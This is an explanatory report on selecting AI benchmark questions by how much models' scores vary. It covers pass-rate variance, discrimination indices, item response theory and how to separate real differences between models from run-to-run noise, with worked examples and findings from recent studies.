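# Choosing AI benchmark questions by how much models' scores differ

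## What it means to choose test items by how much models differ

An AI benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, with rules for marking the answers, used to compare models. Running one can be expensive. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, counted about $46,000 in fees for 242 runs of AI agents (models that work through a task in many steps, with tools). Part of that money goes to questions that don't help compare current models, because all of them fail or all of them succeed. Users can instead look up how earlier models did on each question and keep only the questions on which their scores differed most. The shorter test costs less and often separates the models more, but whether it measures them well depends on why their scores differ.

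### Items, panels and spread

An *item* is one question or task together with its scoring rule. The *panel* is the set of models whose past results guide the choice of items. Their scores form the *response matrix*, a table with one row per model and one column per item. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) presents OpenEval, an archive of such data with more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items, although each dataset covers only 11 to 252 models. The invented matrix below has four models and five items, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

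| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model W | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Model X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Model Y | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Model Z | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pass rate, p | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | |
| Variance, p(1 − p) | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0 | |

The *pass rate*, p, is the share of the panel that gets an item right. The *cross-model variance* is the average squared distance of the scores in one column from the column's mean. For an item scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong, the mean is p. The share p of models that pass are at distance 1 − p from the mean, and the share 1 − p that fail are at distance p, so the variance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). It is zero when every model passes or every model fails, and it peaks at 0.25 when half the models pass.

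Items 1 and 5 cannot help to rank these four models, because all four pass item 1 and all four fail item 5. Removing both items changes the totals from 4, 3, 2, 1 to 3, 2, 1, 0, which leaves the order and the gaps the same. In general, an item that k of n models pass separates k(n − k) pairs of models, one for each combination of a model that passes and a model that fails. That number is n² times the item's variance across models, so ranking items by this variance is the same as ranking them by how many pairs of panel models they separate.

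Many items in real benchmarks don't separate any pair of models. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, Pall (2026) tested 12 models on IndiaFinBench, a set of 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. All 12 models had the same result on 148 of the questions (36.5%). A question that six of the models got right and six got wrong would separate 36 of the 66 pairs.

Choosing by spread has also done well in practice. Ndzomga keeps only tasks with pass rates between 30% and 70%, where the variance is at least 0.21, or 84% of its maximum. Across a range of agent benchmarks, rankings of agents on those tasks had an average rank correlation of 0.910 with rankings on the full benchmark, where 1 is perfect agreement. Random selections of the same size reached 0.816, and the hardest tasks, which almost all agents failed, reached only 0.638. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) ranks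 all the tasks instead, taking first those with pass rates closest to 50%. This is equivalent to ranking by cross-model variance, because the variance for a pass rate p is p(1 − p), which equals 0.25 − (p − 0.5)².

*DISCO* (Rubinstein, Raible and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to choose items on which models disagree. It proves that, for a model drawn at random from the panel, the information its answer to a single item gives about its overall score equals a standard measure of how much the panel's answers to that item disagree. The DISCO method therefore keeps the items with the most disagreement. It compares answers rather than marks, so two models that give different wrong answers count as disagreeing. When results are simply right or wrong and involve no randomness, the information depends only on the item's pass rate and is highest, at one bit, when half the panel passes.

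### Equal variance, unequal worth

Variance records how evenly a panel splits. It does not record which models are on which side. Suppose eight models stand in order from strongest to weakest, and three items each split them four against four:

| Item | Results, strongest to weakest | Variance | Pairs separated | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11110000 | 0.25 | 16 | 16 |
| B | 00001111 | 0.25 | 16 | 0 |
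| C | 10011001 | 0.25 | 16 | 8 |

All three have the maximum variance, yet only A ranks the models correctly. B ranks them backwards, and C gets as many pairs wrong as right. A test made up of A and B would give every model one point out of two, so it could not rank them.

Even A leaves the top four models tied. If models always passed every item that a weaker model passed, only an item that the best model alone passes could separate it from the second best. That item has a pass rate of one in eight and a variance of 0.109, less than half of A's. Keeping only the highest-variance items would therefore discard it and keep many items that duplicate A.

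The information argument does not remove the difficulty. Its proof assumes that each model has a distinct score, so that knowing which model answered is as good as knowing how well it does. By that measure, A, B and C are equally informative, because each narrows eight candidates to four. A predictor trained on the panel, such as the one DISCO trains, can use B by learning to count a correct answer to it against a model, but a plain count of correct answers cannot. Item C is useful only in combination with other items, and only while new models repeat the panel's odd pattern.

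Items like B and C appear in well-known benchmarks. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) ranked six models by their performance on each benchmark, collected 20 answers per model to every item, and flagged the items on which stronger models did worse than weaker ones by more than chance would readily explain. They flagged 48% to 58% of the items on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 4% to 8% on the mathematics set MATH, depending on which six models they used. The choice of models made a larger difference on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the share was 4% with models of one family and 28% with a mixed group. Flagged items are worth checking but aren't necessarily faulty, since a specialised model or a quirk of scoring can produce the same pattern.

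An item that separates more pairs of models also has more chances to rank a pair wrongly. In *Benchmark^2*, Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted the cases in which a larger model fails an item that a smaller model of the same family passes. Across 15 benchmarks, a wide spread of scores rarely occurred together with a low rate of these inversions. ARC's science questions had the lowest inversion rate and also the narrowest spread relative to their average score. This is partly because an item that every model passes cannot produce an inversion. The competition problems of AIME 2024 were an exception, with a wide spread and few inversions.

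Uninformative items therefore appear at both ends of the variance ranking. Items at the bottom are so easy or so hard that every model in the panel gets the same result. They are easy to spot from their pass rates, and they lengthen the test without changing how the models rank. Some items at the top, mixed in with the best ones, separate the models for reasons unrelated to ability, such as a wrong answer key, a formatting habit, or run-to-run noise (the variation in a model's score when it takes the same test again). These items can't be identified from their pass rates, and they can change how the models rank.

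Selecting items by variance removes harmless items and raises the share of misleading ones. If 50 items in a benchmark of 1,000 behave like C, they make up 5% of the full test. If all 50 are among the 100 items with the highest variance, they make up half of the shortened test. Choosing items by how well they separate strong models from weak ones is a stricter rule, but even that may not be enough. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) reports that the 100 items that best separated strong models from weak ones, out of 3,679, scored 0.96 on an index of sensitivity to the test's configuration, compared with an average of 0.85.

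### From examinations to benchmarks

Test-makers have long dealt with items like B through item analysis, in which they study the results of each question across many examinees and measure two properties separately. *Difficulty* is the share of examinees who succeed. *Discrimination* is how strongly success on the item is associated with ability, as measured by the other items. Kelley's index, a classical measure of discrimination, subtracts the pass rate of the bottom 27% of examinees from that of the top 27%. *Learning More from Less* (2026) applies it to language models. For the eight models above, the index is 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C. Cross-model variance is a function of the pass rate, so it reflects difficulty but not discrimination.

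*Item response theory* (IRT) combines the two properties in a statistical model that predicts success on an item from the examinee's ability and the item's characteristics. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that dates to Lord (1952) and Birnbaum (1968). In this version, the information an item gives about one model's ability is p(1 − p) multiplied by the square of the item's discrimination. Ndzomga's argument for the 30–70% band uses only p(1 − p), which in effect treats all items as equally discriminating.

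The p in that formula is the chance that a model of one particular ability answers the item correctly, not the pass rate across the panel. An item that splits the panel evenly is therefore most useful for models near the middle. When Hofmann and colleagues simulated testing a model on HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark, as the model improved through training, the most informative items moved from very easy at the start to very hard at the end. An item that every model in today's panel fails may separate next year's models, provided its answer key is correct.

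Researchers have applied these tools to language models over about a decade. Lalor, Wu and Yu built an evaluation scale with IRT in 2016, and in 2021 Rodriguez and colleagues used IRT to find the informative and the erroneous questions in a reading comprehension leaderboard. Work on shortening benchmarks grew quickly from 2024. The tools do not transfer perfectly, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* lists small samples of models, broken statistical assumptions and the constant change in AI systems among the difficulties.

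### What the chosen set is for

A set of items that serves one purpose well can fail at another. Ranking models is the least demanding purpose, because only their order has to be right. Ndzomga measured how well reduced task sets worked for agents outside the panel. With the best selection method for each benchmark, the average rank correlation stayed between 0.90 and 0.96 across five ways of splitting the agents, while the share of variation in full scores that the sets could predict fell from 0.90 to as low as 0.54. The agreement between the short and full rankings is partly built in, because the full benchmark includes the selected tasks, and tasks on which all agents score the same add nothing to the differences between agents. The agreement shows that the short test can stand in for the full one, but not that either measures ability.

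Estimating the *full-benchmark score*, the score a model would get on every item, requires more, because the omitted items still count towards it. In the four-model matrix, the full scores are 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%. On the three items with any spread, the same models score 100%, 67%, 33% and 0%. The models stay in the same order, but every score is wrong, so the user needs a rule for converting these scores into full-benchmark scores. The trained predictor in DISCO is one such rule. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, Rubinstein and colleagues report an average error of 1.07 percentage points with 99.3% less evaluation compute.

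*Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers, calls this kind of work *compression*. Compression runs only part of a fixed full evaluation, and succeeds if the score or ranking recovered from that part is close enough to the full result. The survey distinguishes it from *repair*, which removes bad questions to make a cleaner benchmark, even if scores and rankings change. If a question has a wrong answer key, for example, a perfect compression reproduces the error's effect on the full score, while a repair corrects or deletes the question.

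One of the survey's examples of repair is by Qian and colleagues, who used their quality measures to cut benchmarks to 35% of their items. The average score of their strongest model, Qwen3-32B, rose from 69.1% to 92.3%, and that of the weakest, a distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, fell from 28.5% to 15.2%. The order of the models hardly changed. The new scores are legitimate as scores on a repaired benchmark, though they would be useless as estimates of the original scores. But Ling and colleagues hold that a repaired benchmark needs to be validated as a new one, and a ranking similar to the old one is not enough to do that.

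Keeping the items whose scores vary most across models and reporting the plain score on them falls between the two. Ling and colleagues treat filters for difficult or discriminative items as a boundary case because such filters start from an existing benchmark, as compression does, but score the reduced set directly without reconstructing the original result. Anyone who builds a set this way has to decide whether to claim that it matches the old benchmark, which requires a comparison with full runs, or that it improves on the old benchmark, which requires evidence from outside the old scores.

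Variance is a poor basis for choosing items when the test is meant to check that a model meets a standard. If every model on the panel refuses a request for help with a crime, the item has zero variance and doesn't help rank the models. It still belongs in the test, because the tester needs to know whether the next model will also refuse.

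## Measuring the spread of scores and removing chance

Selecting questions for comparing models starts with the variance of each question's scores across the models tested. If each model answered each question only once, this variance combines lasting differences between models with chance, and only repeated runs can separate the two.

### Calculating an item's variance

For an item marked right or wrong, the variance is p(1 − p). Some items have graded scores between 0 and 1, such as the share of tests a program passes, and their variance has to be calculated from the individual scores, as the average squared distance from the mean. If half the panel scores 0.5 and half scores 0.9, the mean is 0.7, every model is 0.2 away from it, and the variance is 0.04. If half scored 0 and half scored 1, the variance would be 0.25.

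Changing how an item is marked can raise its variance even when the models' work stays the same. If half the models score 0.5 and half score 0.9, the variance is 0.04. With a pass mark of 0.6, the first half fail and the second half pass, so the variance rises to 0.25. All-or-nothing marking gives the largest variance possible for a given mean. A score s between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its square, so the mean of s² is at most the mean score μ. The variance equals the mean of s² minus μ², so it is at most μ(1 − μ), and it reaches that limit only when every score is 0 or 1. If a benchmark contains both all-or-nothing and partial-credit items, a single ranking by variance will tend to put the all-or-nothing items on top. Ranking each kind separately avoids this.

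In *Putting HUMANS first*, Gan, Held and Yang (2026) tested variance-based selection on about 16,000 items from 40 audio tasks, after converting every score to a scale from 0 to 1. They chose the items whose scores varied most across 12 models, whatever task the items came from. For six other models, scores on the top 50 items correlated with full-benchmark scores at 0.716, compared with 0.856 for 50 random items. Random samples reached 0.90 with 83 items, while the high-variance sets stayed below that level even with 1,000. Gan and colleagues did not isolate the cause. The random samples had the advantage of drawing evenly from the 40 tasks, which count equally in the full score, but mixed marking scales and ties may also have hurt the variance method.

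Ties are unavoidable in a panel of that size. If 12 models each take a right-or-wrong item once, k passes give the same variance as 12 − k, so only seven values are possible: 0, 0.076, 0.139, 0.188, 0.222, 0.243 and 0.25. If 16,000 such items were spread evenly over the 13 possible pass counts (0 to 12), about 1,230 would tie at 0.25. A "top 50" would then depend on the order of the items in the file, or on whatever else the sorting program uses to break ties. A panel of 100 models gives 51 values, but the highest are so close together (0.2500, 0.2499, 0.2496) that their order means little. A second criterion, such as discrimination or coverage, is a better way to break ties.

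### Separating real differences from chance

Language models usually generate their answers with some randomness, so a model has a probability of passing an item rather than a fixed result. Call that probability π, and let Y be the result, 0 or 1, of one run by a model drawn from the panel. The law of total variance states that the variance of Y equals the variance of the models' averages plus the average of the variances within each model. A model's average is π, and the variance of its single result is π(1 − π), so

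Var(Y) = Var(π) + E[π(1 − π)],

where E stands for the average over models. The first term is the real difference between models, or signal. The second is run-to-run noise. Their sum simplifies to p(1 − p), where p is the average of π. The total therefore depends only on the average chance of passing, and one run per model gives no clue to how it divides. Averaging R independent runs per model leaves the first term alone and divides the second by R.

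| Item | Models' chances of passing | Signal | Noise | Variance, one run | Variance, average of ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | all 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| Clean split | half 1, half 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Blurred split | half 0.8, half 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.106 |
| Four options, all models guess | all 0.25 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.019 |
| Four options, half know and half guess | half 1, half 0.25 | 0.141 | 0.094 | 0.234 | 0.150 |

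The coin flip and the clean split have the same variance after one run, but after ten runs the clean split's variance is ten times larger. The table gives expected values for a large panel. In a panel of n models, dividing the sum of squares by n makes the noise slightly too small, by a factor of (n − 1)/n. Dividing by n − 1 corrects this.

A four-option question that no model can answer has a variance of 0.1875 from guessing alone. This is higher than the variance of 0.16 for a question that one model in five reliably answers and the rest reliably miss. Running the models repeatedly reveals the guessing only if the guesses change from run to run. A model that always picks option C when it doesn't know the answer will get the same result every time, and the calculation will count that as a real difference.

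With R runs per model, the two parts can be estimated for each item as follows:

1. For each model, calculate the share of its runs that pass, q.
2. Average q(1 − q) over the models and multiply by R/(R − 1). This estimates the noise in a single run.
3. Calculate the variance of the q values across models, dividing by n − 1.
4. Subtract the noise estimate divided by R. The remainder estimates the signal.

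Suppose four models pass 5, 4, 1 and 0 of their five runs. Their shares are 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0, and the variance of these shares is 0.227. The average of q(1 − q) is 0.08, which becomes 0.10 after the correction in step 2. Subtracting 0.10/5 from the variance leaves a signal of 0.207. When the models hardly differ on an item, the estimate can fall below zero, and the item can be treated as having no signal.

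Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, use the same formulas to split one model's variance across problems. The subtraction in step 4 is needed even with many questions, because the bias it removes is present in every question and doesn't average out. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, tested a similar correction on pairs of models with five answers per question. Without it, the estimate of lasting differences was off by 70% even with 2,000 questions.

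The split should also be made one item at a time. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) warns that pooling raw scores from several tasks counts differences between the tasks as differences between the systems, which inflates the apparent signal. It also treats runs that never made a genuine attempt separately, which is useful for graded agent tasks. An agent that scores 0.9 when it works but crashes to 0 in one run out of five has a run-to-run variance of 0.13, about three times the variance between models that score 0.5 and models that score 0.9.

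### How much of the spread is chance in practice

Wang measured the noise for more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks and settings. For each pair, Wang took the difference between the two models' scores on every question and split the variance of those differences into two parts. One part comes from a model giving different answers to the same question in different runs. The other remains after averaging over runs and reflects how much one model's advantage varies from question to question. MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, had the most data, with about 1,000 answers per model to each problem.

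Run-to-run noise was usually larger than the lasting differences. On MATH500, the standard error due to lasting differences was typically less than half of that due to run-to-run noise. The companion data page, *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals* (2026), reports a more extreme case, from 150 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. The standard error of the difference between two models' scores was 1.9 percentage points in total, and 0.22 points without run-to-run noise. Squaring these figures shows that lasting differences accounted for only about 1% of the variance. If someone ran two such models once and kept the tasks on which they differed, they would mostly keep tasks on which the models differed by chance. A panel of models with a wide range of ability should do better, since closely matched models have few real differences.

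Zhou and colleagues seem to find much less noise. They ran 16 models five times on 99 recent programming problems under each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. For the median model, about a quarter of the single-run variance was noise. Part of the difference comes from temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Zhou and colleagues used 0.3, while Wang found that run-to-run noise tends to dominate between 0.7 and 1. On CRUXEval, a test of code reasoning, it dominated at 0.8 but not at 0.2.

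The larger reason is that Zhou and colleagues compare the noise with differences in difficulty between problems, which are large, while Wang compares it with differences between two models on the same problem. Those are small because similar models do badly on the same problems. Wang's comparison is more relevant here because choosing items by cross-model variance relies on differences between models.

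*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) tested how well a single run identifies the individual questions on which two models differ. The study ran Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, two versions of a small Meta model, ten times each on 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. It then compared the reliable differences across those runs with the differences in a single run. The single run missed 179 of the 425 questions on which the versions reliably differed (42%). Of the 329 questions on which the single run showed a difference, 83 (25%) had no reliable difference across the repeated runs. Some of the mismatch may come from temperature, because the single run used 0 and the repeated runs used 0.7.

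A low figure for "repeat effects" can be misleading. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributes only 0.6% to 1.2% of the variance in its scores to repeats, but it defines a repeat effect as a shift in the average of a whole run. If a model gets one item right that it previously got wrong, and another wrong that it previously got right, the average doesn't change. Those changes are instead counted in the unexplained quarter of the variance.

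Noise also differs from model to model. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) ran agents three times on cases that required tracing a failure to its cause. Agents using the weaker of two models solved 32% to 36% of the cases in some runs but not all, compared with 7% to 8% for agents using the stronger one. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) ran up to 64 trials per question on GAIA, a test of multi-step tasks with tools. On its hardest level, GPT-4o scored 6.6%, and run-to-run noise made up 70% of the variance in its results. GPT-5 scored 44.2%, and noise made up 37% of the variance. Because the noise term averages over the panel, a few erratic models can raise the variance of many items.

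### How many models and how many runs

Testing more models cannot make up for a lack of repeated runs. If a thousand models each ran once, the variance of their scores would be very close to 0.25 for both the coin-flip item and the clean split. Telling them apart takes at least two runs per model. Two runs of a model that passes with probability π give different results with probability 2π(1 − π), so half the share of models with differing results estimates the noise. If 12 models each run twice, the chance that a coin-flip item shows no differing results is 1 in 4,096.

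The estimate is still rough for a single item. With 12 models and an item that each model has a 50% chance of passing, the standard error of the noise estimate is about 0.07 with two runs per model and 0.02 with five. A larger panel helps show whether the spread would be similar among other models. When the pass rate is one half, its standard error is 0.14 with 12 models and 0.05 with 100.

Published advice on how many times to repeat a run varies widely. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs, and Cacioli estimates that two runs give a reliability of 0.80 and three give 0.90. These figures apply to distinguishing easy items from hard ones for a given model, or to measuring noise over a whole benchmark. Identifying single items on which models differ takes more runs. For agents, Mustahsan and colleagues found that their estimates of the noise share settled after 8 to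 16 runs on structured tasks and needed at least 32 on complex reasoning.

Running every item that many times is rarely practical, but the repeat runs can be limited to the items with the highest variance in a first run. With 1,000 items and 12 models, five runs of everything would take 60,000 item runs. One run of everything takes 12,000, and four more runs of the 200 highest-variance items add 9,600, for a total of 21,600. The final estimates for those 200 items should use only the four new runs, because chance raised the variance of some of them in the first run. This method will miss a few good items whose first-run variance was low by chance.

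Repeats are useful only if they are independent. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) found that the service passing requests to the models had returned stored copies of earlier responses for 99.8% of the repeats, which made the noise appear to be zero. Anand discovered this by checking the response identifiers.

Even independent repeats do not remove effects that stay fixed throughout the test. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, points out that averaging over runs does not remove the effect of the chosen temperature or scoring method, which can only be measured by varying that choice. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, between the setups with the most and the least computing resources.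 If the models in a response matrix ran on different setups, that gap would still look like a real difference between models after ten repeats each.

### Dividing spread by noise

Selecting questions for spread can also raise the noise, so spread has to be judged relative to noise. Anand studied open-ended prompts marked from 0 to 5 by other language models, and used a separate judge to pick the prompts with the highest variance between systems. Differences between systems made up 16.6% of the variance in scores on the chosen prompts, against 4.1% to 4.5% on two public sets, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2. But the smallest difference that 30 prompts, one judge and one run could detect was also larger, at 1.24 points against 0.58–0.71 on those two sets and a third, Arena-Hard. On balance, the chosen prompts were more reliable than MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2 and slightly less reliable than Arena-Hard.

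*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024), an early large study of benchmark noise, covered 13 benchmarks and more than 280 models, counting saved copies from different points in training. It centred on ten models with seven billion parameters, identical except for the random numbers they started from, with 21 saved copies of each. The standard deviation between the ten models' scores was 0.21 percentage points on HellaSwag, which has 10,042 questions, and 2.15 points on COPA, which has 100. Removing questions with low discrimination did little to reduce the variance. Wang's explanation for such failures is that, when run-to-run noise is high, a small number of questions cannot give a reliable signal and the noise cannot be reliably traced to particular questions.

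Madaan and colleagues also reported signal-to-noise ratios, but they divided a benchmark's average score by its standard deviation. That ratio can be high even when the benchmark doesn't separate the models. On MMLU, for example, it was 52, although their models scored 25.9% and guessing gives 25%.

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) instead divide the spread between models, which they call signal, by noise. Signal is the gap between the highest and lowest scores, divided by the mean score. Noise is the standard deviation of a model's score over its last few training checkpoints (saved copies), also divided by the mean. They tested the ratio on a common practice in which developers train small models on several candidate datasets and use the results to choose data for a large one. With 25 datasets, neither signal nor noise alone predicted how often small models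 ranked the datasets in the same order as models with one billion parameters, but the ratio did, with a correlation of 0.791 across benchmarks.

Ranking the parts of a benchmark by this ratio also produced better subsets. Sixteen of MMLU's 57 subjects had a higher ratio than the full test and raised the share of correct decisions by 2.6%. Six subtasks of AutoBencher, a machine-written benchmark, raised it by 5%. These results came from ranking whole subjects or subtasks using small models, so they do not show that ranking individual questions works for the strongest models.

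Changing the scoring had a larger effect. Heineman and colleagues replaced right-or-wrong marks with a continuous measure of the probability a model gives to the correct answer. The ratio rose from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a set of programming problems. The new scores also led to better decisions on 90% of the benchmarks. Right-or-wrong marks produce the most variance for a given mean, so a ranking by raw variance would favour them even when much of that variance is noise.

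A benchmark's average score can be steady between training runs even when its individual items are noisy. HellaSwag had the smallest variation between training runs in Madaan and colleagues' study. But in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) measured this variation for each item in a smaller family of models, and found HellaSwag's items among the noisiest they tested. These findings can both be true because chance movements on 10,000 items largely cancel in the average. They cancel far less in a selection of 50, so anyone choosing items needs to measure each item's noise.

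Low noise doesn't guarantee a correct answer key either. In 20 MMLU subjects, at least 5% of questions have errors. Heineman and colleagues found that 10 of these subjects were among the 20 with the lowest ratios, compared with about seven expected by chance.

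## Testing whether an item separates stronger models from weaker ones

Repeated runs can show that models really differ on an item, but not that the stronger models are the ones that pass it. To check this, testers compare results on the item with results on the rest of the benchmark. The simplest measure is the difference in pass rate between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring models. A correlation uses the results of every model, and item response theory fits a curve for each item that relates a model's ability to its chance of passing. All three methods measure ability by the other items, so they work only if most of those items are sound.

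### The high-low index

Kelley's index for an item is the pass rate of the top 27% of models in the panel minus that of the bottom 27%, with models ranked by their total score on all the other items. The 27% cutoff is a compromise, because smaller groups differ more in ability but larger groups give steadier pass rates. In a panel of 100 models, each group has 27 members. If 24 of the top group and 6 of the bottom group pass, the index is 0.89 − 0.22 = 0.67.

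In a panel of 12, each group has only three models, so chance alone often produces high values of the index. Suppose every model has a 50% chance of passing an item, whatever its ability. The index will be at least 0.67 for 11% of items and a perfect 1 for about 1.6%. With 27 models in each group, 0.67 is almost five standard errors from zero, so chance would practically never produce it.

The index also leaves out the models in the middle of the ranking. In the panel of 12, any item that the top three pass and the bottom three fail scores 1, regardless of whether the other six pass it. The index is best as a quick first check on a large panel, since it is easy to calculate from a sorted table.

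### The correlation with the rest of the test

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* uses the *item-rest correlation*, r, which is the correlation across the panel between the models' scores on one item and their totals on all the other items. The total excludes that item because every item correlates with itself. In a test of 25 unrelated items with equal variance, each item has a correlation of 0.2 with the full total only because the total includes that item.

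The paper calculates r for 567 MMLU items, using 66 models from before November 2023. To illustrate these values, it sorts the models into six equal groups by their total scores on the other items and plots each group's pass rate. For item 496, where r is 0.84, stronger groups pass more often. For items 55 and 374, r is near zero or negative, and some models that did well on the rest of the test did worse on these items.

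A second analysis covers 1,000 MMLU-Pro items and 72 models from after June 2024. A smaller share of these items had low correlations than in MMLU, and this held at most levels of difficulty, although the different panels of models may explain some of the gap. Some MMLU-Pro items separated the models poorly even though experts had reviewed them.

The correlation uses every model, so it gets more information from a small panel than the high-low index does, but it is still imprecise. For an item unrelated to ability, the standard error of r is about 0.30 with 12 models and 0.12 with 66. With 12 models, about one such item in 20 will reach 0.5 by chance. A panel of that size can reveal an item on which weaker models do much better than stronger ones, but it can't rank the good items.

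Run-to-run noise lowers r because chance results on one item are unrelated to results on the others. Suppose eight models have totals of 8, 7, 6 and so on down to 1 on the other items. If the top four always pass an item and the bottom four always fail, r is 0.87. If the top four pass 80% of the time and the bottom four 20%, the expected r from single runs is about 0.52, even though both items have a single-run variance of 0.25. Averaging ten runs per model would raise r to about 0.80.

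The pass rate also limits how high r can go, as these results for the same eight models show:

| Results, strongest to weakest | Pass rate | Pairs in the wrong order | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11110000 | 0.5 | 0 of 16 | 0.87 |
| 11000000 | 0.25 | 0 of 12 | 0.76 |
| 10000000 | 0.125 | 0 of 7 | 0.58 |
| 11010100 | 0.5 | 3 of 16 | 0.55 |

The item that only the best model passes puts no pair of models in the wrong order, yet its correlation is hardly higher than that of an item that puts three pairs in the wrong order. The correlation therefore understates how well very easy and very hard items separate stronger models from weaker ones. Comparing items with similar pass rates avoids most of this problem.

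### Spread multiplied by correlation

The variance of the total score shows exactly how an item's spread and its correlation combine. If X₁ to Xₙ are the scores on the items and T is their total, then

Var(T) = Cov(X₁, T) + Cov(X₂, T) + … + Cov(Xₙ, T).

Each item's contribution to the variance of the total score is its covariance with the total, which equals the item's standard deviation times the total's standard deviation times the correlation between item and total. The total's standard deviation is the same for every item, so contributions differ only because of the item's standard deviation and its correlation with the total. Ranking items by variance ignores that correlation.

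In the four-model matrix at the start of this report, the totals were 4, 3, 2 and 1, with a variance of 1.25. Items 2, 3 and 4 contribute 0.375, 0.5 and 0.375 to that variance, and the two items on which every model scored the same contribute nothing. The items' own variances add up to 0.625, half of the variance of the totals. The other half arises because models that pass one item tend to pass others too.

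In a long test, that second part makes up most of the variance. With 100 items of equal variance and an average correlation of 0.1 between items, the items' own variances make up only 9% of the variance of the total. An item with a pass rate of 50% has a standard deviation of 0.5, so if its correlation with the total is 0.1, it contributes 0.05 to the total's standard deviation. An item with a pass rate of 10% has a standard deviation of only 0.3, but with a correlation of 0.5 it contributes 0.15, three times as much. An item with a negative correlation reduces the spread of the models' totals.

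The product is higher for items that agree with the rest of the test, so a group of near-duplicates will score well on it. Anyone choosing a balanced set has to deal with that overlap separately.

### Slopes and information

The version of item response theory that Hofmann and colleagues use, the two-parameter model, gives the chance P that a model passes an item as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

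Here θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which the chance of passing is one half. The slope, a, sets how fast that chance rises with ability, so it measures discrimination. The zero and unit of the ability scale are conventions, so slopes from two separate fits are comparable only if the scales match.

The chance of passing an item rises with ability at a rate of aP(1 − P), the slope of the item's curve (the signal). A single right-or-wrong result has a variance of P(1 − P) (the noise). The item's information about ability is the slope squared divided by the variance, which is a²P(1 − P). Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the sum.

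| Slope, a | Chance of passing, P | Variance, P(1 − P) | Information | Items needed for a standard error of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 256 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 45 |

The first two items have the same variance, but the first gives 16 times as much information as the second. The third has about a third of the second's variance but nearly six times its information. A rule that keeps only items with pass rates near 50% could discard the third item and keep the second.

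A steep slope is useful only for models whose ability is close to the item's difficulty. For a model three units above that difficulty, an item with a slope of 2 gives information of 0.01, because the model passes 99.8% of the time. An item with a slope of 0.5 gives 0.037 at the same distance.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, show what happens when a tester ignores this. They fitted item curves to the results of 12 models, including four deliberately weak ones, on 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. They then selected 1,000 items in different ways and compared the model rankings each set produced with a ranking based on human votes. The table measures agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 when two rankings agree on as many pairs of models as they disagree on.

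| Items used | Variance of scores, weak models included | Agreement, weak models included | Variance of scores, strong models only | Agreement, strong models only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.0434 | 0.64 | 0.0010 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 with the steepest slopes | 0.1805 | 0.60 | 0.0000 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 with the most information | 0.0039 | 0.69 | 0.0030 | 0.90 |

The variance of the mixed group's scores was about four times as high on the steepest items as on the full set, but the steepest items ranked the models slightly less well. They separated the weak models from the strong ones but did not separate the strong ones from each other. The most informative items gave the mixed group the smallest spread in scores and the best ranking. The 0.90 figure is less impressive than it looks, because it means one pair was out of order among only seven models, and the same models supplied the data used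 to choose the items.

Among the benchmarks, MATH had the highest average slope (1.58) and GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, had the lowest (0.86). But GPQA Diamond had the highest average information and MATH was joint lowest, probably because GPQA's items were better matched to the strong models. Slopes also varied between single items. A question that used the price of a gelato to convert lire into dollars had a slope of 2.62, while a HellaSwag item about what a girl talking in her yard does next had a slope of 0.004.

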